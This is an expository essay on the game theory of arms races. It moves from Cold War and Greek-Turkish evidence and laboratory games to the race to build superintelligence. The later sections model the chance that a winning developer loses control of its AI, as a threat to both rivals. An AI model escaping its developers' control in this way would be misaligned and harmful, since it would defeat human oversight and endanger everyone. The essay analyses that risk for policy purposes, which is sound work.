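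Internal files are better evidence than a questionnaire, because the people who wrote them were trying to persuade colleagues and did not expect the public to read them soon. But they become public very late. Evangelista drew on a memo that the secretary of defense sent to President Eisenhower in June 1955. Officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in 1989, after Evangelista asked for a review.

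A refusal to sign still does not establish deadlock. Suppose a government has the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs and would honour a treaty, but sees a chance c that its rival would cheat. Signing is worth 3(1 − c) on average and refusing is worth 1, so the government refuses if c is above two-thirds, even though it would prefer mutual disarmament. The reasons officials gave each other are therefore better evidence of a government's preferences than their vote. One set of talks also can't show what the superpowers preferred throughout the Cold War. In 1963 the same two governments signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests.

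Some former American officials think the Soviet Union would have kept building weapons whatever the United States did. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) argue in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate American restraint. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The National Institute for Public Policy published the study in answer to critics of American nuclear modernisation, and many of the people it cites had worked on American defence policy. Even if Brown was right, his remark fits deadlock and a single play of the prisoner's dilemma equally well, so it does not show whether Soviet leaders would have preferred both sides disarming to both sides arming.

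The same study also cites research that found a more complicated relationship than simple reaction or indifference. A 1995 report for the Pentagon concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended more on its defence industry's need for steady production. An official American history of the competition up to 1972 found "complex patterns of mutual influence".

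### Greece and Turkey, 1958–1997

If states do reciprocate, the pattern should appear in their military budgets. Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, tested this on Greece and Turkey, hostile neighbours that were both members of NATO. They treated each year as a round in which each country spends either a high or a low share of its national output on the military. They could not observe the payoffs, so they estimated each country's strategy, meaning how likely it was to spend heavily next year given what both countries were doing this year.

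Military spending in Greece and Turkey split fairly clearly into low and high periods. Greece spent an average of 4.4 per cent of output in its low periods and 6.5 per cent in its high ones, while Turkey spent 3.9 and 5.3 per cent.

| Years | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1960 | Low | Low |
| 1961–1967 | Low | High |
| 1968–1973 | Low | Low |
| 1974–1983 | High | High |
| 1984–1988 | High | Low |
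| 1989–1997 | Low | Low |

Smith and colleagues then compared a model that allowed any kind of dependence between the two countries with several stricter ones. They rejected a stricter model if a statistic measuring how much worse it fitted exceeded a critical value. They rejected tit-for-tat by a wide margin, with a statistic of 30.9 when Turkey copied Greece and 40.2 when Greece copied Turkey, against a critical value of 23.21 at the 1 per cent level. This is plausible given the table, because a country that copied its rival every year could not have stayed at a different level for seven years, as Greece did in the 1960s. They did not reject a model in which each country ignored the other's current level, which had a statistic of 9.2 against a critical value of 15.51 at the 5 per cent level.

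A country's own spending in one year did predict its spending in the next. When Greece was at its high level of spending, it had a 96 per cent chance of staying there the next year, and Turkey had a 93 per cent chance of staying at its low level. Smith and colleagues think political and bureaucratic inertia explains this better than an arms race does.

Passing the test is only limited evidence for independence, because in 40 years Greece changed level just twice and Turkey four times. Both changed in the same year only once, in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus. The independent model can treat that as a coincidence or a common shock, but the invasion was also the most obvious confrontation between the two countries. A country that ignores its rival's current spending could also still be in a prisoner's dilemma, where arming is the dominant strategy, so the result is stronger evidence against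 reciprocity than against any particular set of payoffs.

The Greek-Turkish study is even weaker evidence about the superpowers. Greece and Turkey shared an alliance and a Soviet threat, and each had other worries, such as Yugoslavia's wars for Greece and the Kurdish conflict for Turkey. Military spending as a share of national output also measures a government's priorities rather than its weapons, so a superpower could keep its share flat while doubling its warheads. Smith and colleagues accept that other rivalries may call for other methods, and note that earlier research had found that India's and Pakistan's military budgets reacted to each other in a fairly stable way.

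### Missiles, factories and students

Laboratory experiments can show how people behave in a known game, but they can't show which game two governments are in, because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

In the 1960s Rapoport helped to design a disarmament game that let players disarm by degrees. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, gave each of 128 male students 20 tokens, with a missile on one side and a factory on the other. A player who turned a missile into a factory lost 1 unit and gave the other player 2. If both converted everything, each got 20, and if neither converted anything, each got 0. If one converted everything and the other nothing, the first got −20 and the second got 40. Half of the students instead played with plain coloured tokens and were told nothing about missiles.

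After 55 rounds, 26 of the 64 pairs had disarmed almost completely, 17 were almost fully armed and 21 were somewhere between. Neither talk of missiles nor a player's attitude to international cooperation made any difference to these totals. One active campaigner for disarmament kept re-arming at his partner's expense and explained that the chance of a large gain was too tempting.

Early moves mattered more. In the first five rounds, players in the pairs that later disarmed converted an average of 8.5 tokens a round, against 4.8 in the pairs that ended up armed. One player usually had to go first. In 10 of the 26 disarming pairs, only one player had gone more than halfway at the start, compared with 2 of the 17 armed pairs. But offers that the partner didn't soon return didn't lead to disarmament. Pairs also did better if they began with a slow version of the game, in which they converted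 their tokens in twenty small steps. Pilisuk and colleagues suspect that the slower pace gave players time to reconsider, though they admit that boredom may have contributed, since the main thing to do in each step was disarm.

In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested his own theory in the laboratory. Some people played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, against an opponent that either matched their moves from the start or first cooperated unconditionally and then began matching. Both groups stayed competitive when the opponent only matched. When the opponent opened with unconditional cooperation, people cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs would lead one to expect this, because opening with cooperation corrects a false belief in the perceptual dilemma but mainly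 offers something to exploit in the prisoner's dilemma.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on matching. Pilisuk (1984) found in *Experimenting with the Arms Race* that a matching opponent and a conciliatory one were both very effective at moving people towards disarmament. The success of matching may depend on whether the other player starts with a friendly move. Pilisuk also let players inspect each other's weapons or launch a surprise attack. Some used inspections to deceive, and others attacked out of fear even when the attack had almost no chance of succeeding.

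### Rockets that nobody should buy

In a newer experiment, players had no material reason to attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy a rocket for 1 dollar. A player with more rockets than the other could pay 1.50 dollars to strike, and the other player then lost all earlier winnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike caused these losses for both.

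A strike costs money and earns nothing, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never strike. They would therefore never need a rocket. The students behaved very differently:

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | $7.60 |
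| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | $2.43 |
| The same head start, but the players can also trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | $3.27 |

Abbink and colleagues attribute the arming and the strikes mainly to fear, and most of the evidence fits. In the basic game, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and in nine of them that player struck immediately. This is close to Schelling's burglar example. But fear can't explain every strike, because three players struck in the last round, when their partners could no longer hurt them.

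Equal players kept the peace but spent heavily on rockets. In 12 of the 29 pairs in the basic game, both players bought a rocket in every round and neither ever got ahead. Trade made strikes less common between unequal players, presumably because a ruined partner has nothing to sell, but it did not significantly change spending on rockets. In a different laboratory game, described in *The Costs of Conflict*, cooperation rose by nearly a third when the damage from fighting grew with the players' arms. This supports Jervis's expectation that a lower P encourages restraint.

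The result for hidden rockets is harder to reconcile with the case for inspection. A student who could see the other player's rockets knew exactly when a strike would be safe. Theorists had already disagreed about whether secrecy does harm. O'Neill describes one model in which it does and another in which two aggressive governments would both be safer if they kept their strength secret, but can't resist revealing it. In the rocket game, a player with a lead of one rocket, or even half of one, could destroy the other at no risk. A rival can't do that to a country whose missile submarines can survive an attack, so such a country gives away much less by letting its missiles be counted.

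## The same dispute over the race to build advanced AI

In the rocket experiment, students attacked more often when they could count each other's weapons. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) had already described a similar danger, using a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This race differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may lose control of what it has built, and everyone, including the winner, then suffers.

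### Trading safety for speed

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety level does.

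Suppose no team knows anyone's capability and all choose the same s. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting another team win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

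se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety (s = 1).

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both teams were fully safe, each would expect 1/2. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both would prefer mutual restraint, but neither gains by being more careful alone. The problem disappears if µ rises to 2 or e falls to 0.5. It gets worse with five teams, as the safety level falls to 0.2.

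The likeness to a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how finely teams can adjust their safety. Against a fully safe rival, a team gains by dropping to 0.8 but loses by dropping straight to 0.5, because the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the risk. If each team had only two safety levels to choose from, the payoffs would be:

| Choice of safety level | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
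| 1 or 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 or 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Stag hunt |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. On these numbers, a safety agreement mainly has to prevent the first small cut.

Knowing more about capabilities makes matters worse. With two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

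| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only its own | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is especially dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret could also make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

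### What the winner would win

At this model's maximum enmity (e = 1), a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The newer dispute is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work, and a central question is whether governments would see a rival's victory that way.

The usual case against a moratorium treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does. On this view, if the United States stops and China continues, China wins, so the United States should race whatever China does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.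 But such a plan, like a military budget, would look the same in a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of an American race assume: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. They then argue that these assumptions make racing disastrous in three ways:

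- A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack before the project was finished.
- An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic to lose control of. To gain such a lead it would also have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

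Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first.) By the stag-hunt formula, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspection could work even if it is far from perfect.

The threshold is this low only because S, the payoff for holding back alone, is only slightly worse than the payoff for a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman assume that being at an adversary's mercy is the worst possible outcome for a state. If S were −50 instead of 0, the state would need to be at least 86 per cent confident that its rival would hold back too. The threshold stays low only if a mutual race is almost as bad as losing one. That is plausible if the race will probably end in war or an uncontrolled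 AI, but not if the winner will probably keep control of its AI.

One of their own examples shows how a state could know the danger and still race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it races, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It also thinks any result of China building one would be as terrible as losing control of its own, so it races. If inspection cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the United States would hold back.

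Katzke and Futerman think inspecting superintelligence projects would be manageable, although they expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian systems look alike and both are widely used. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see from a distance. They concede that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

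### The belief that divides the two camps

Whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on d, the probability it assigns to the winner losing control of its AI. Let a controlled victory be worth 1, and let both a rival's victory and an uncontrolled AI be worth 0. Suppose a state that races alone is sure to finish first, and two racing states have equal chances. Then T = 1 − d, P = (1 − d)/2 and S = 0. If mutual restraint is worth 0.7, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when d rises above 30 per cent, because T then falls below 0.7. A state that puts d at 10 per cent is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 0.9, while a state that puts d at 50 per cent is in a stag hunt, with T at 0.5.

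Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue that any non-negligible danger would make both countries prefer restraint. In this example a 10 per cent danger isn't enough, but it would be if restraint were worth more than 0.9. The camps may therefore also disagree about how attractive a world without superintelligence would be. The risks of war and domestic tyranny also lower the value of winning, even for someone who thinks d is small.

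Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. But the payoffs that matter are those of political leaders, who may not share the researchers' fears. A government that thinks control will be easy will race whatever its rival does. A cautious rival that knows this has to race too, much as one dangerous player was enough to change Schelling's game. Two cautious governments could also make the mistake Plous described, each believing that only the other wants to win.

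### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel and colleagues explicitly model the risk of losing control. Two states each choose to pause or to race. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a pausing state that wins has none. A safe victory gives the winner a payoff of 1 and its rival 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control gives both states −C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning.

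The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With σ at 0.1 and two equally capable states, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If W is 1, the payoffs at different values of C are:

| Cost of losing control (C) | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
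| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt: both pause or both race |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

The game becomes a stag hunt when C passes about 1.6, and pausing becomes the dominant strategy at about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if speed is a less reliable way to win. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces them to 0.8 and 5.9, and raising σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2.

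Unequal rivals can face a different problem. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 per cent of the time if both raced. Pausing is its best choice whatever its rival does, because it will probably win even if it is careful. But the state behind still races if C is below about 3.9, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The model may make a moratorium look easier than it is. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, so a pause is worth half a safe victory to each of two equal rivals. A pause that only postponed the problem would be worth less. If it were worth 0.3 to each state instead of 0.5, C would have to reach about 3.2 before a state would join a rival's pause. The model also treats the race as a single choice and assumes that both governments agree on C, and Roussel and colleagues name both assumptions as things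 to change in future work.

They acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI that October, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month. These are fairly weak evidence of what leaders would give up, because a government can sign a declaration without slowing down, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition.

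### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states rely on fear of a rival's response instead of trust. Each state would deter the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to achieving it, with cyberattacks at first and bombs if necessary.

The AI race resembles chicken once a rival has threatened to attack the leading state. The leading state can stop or continue, the rival can give way or attack, and both may think war is the worst outcome. But a driver who swerves in chicken loses only face. If the rival expects the leading state's superintelligence to leave it permanently defenceless, giving way may be no better than war, so it has little reason to back down. The leading state would then be wise to stop if it believed the threat. If the rival thinks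 it could catch up later, or that its nuclear weapons would still protect it, giving way is bearable and both sides have reason to bluff.

Katzke and Futerman add that secrecy doesn't easily solve the leader's problem. Rivals will keep pace if spies can steal the leader's research. If the spies can't, rivals have more reason to attack, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited.

### An AI race for a £2 prize

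Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Paired players acted as technology companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company 1 step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, giving nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

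In each round, players also scored 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player scored 2.4 and the other 0.6. On these payoffs alone, the game is deadlock, since both players do better when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe.

The risk of a setback changes this. A winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Two players who are always safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2), or 68(1 − p), so mutual safety is better once p passes about 13 per cent. For players who make the same choice throughout, the three versions of the experiment were:

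| Maximum risk (p) | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

By this calculation, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when p is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the versions tested a value in that range. But players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Someone who chose Unsafe once and then copied a consistently safe opponent would win by half a step at very little risk, so a player who always chose Safe could be exploited even when p was 60 or 90 per cent.

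Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with the odds more than doubling in the simpler analyses. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind predicted unsafe play only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

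The experiment also leaves out the feature that matters most to Roussel and colleagues, which is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the loser as well as the winner. In the game, only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid the danger by staying behind. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The models chose Unsafe between 17 and 83 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 56 per cent for people.

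### A hotline, but no slowdown

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That could mean he prefers winning to mutual restraint, or only that he doesn't expect China to hold back.

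The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the next steps on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share methods of testing advanced models before release. If the tests changed leaders' minds about how easily a developer could lose control, they could affect how each government ranks the outcomes. The incident channel has the narrower purpose of stopping one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. As of mid-November, the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).
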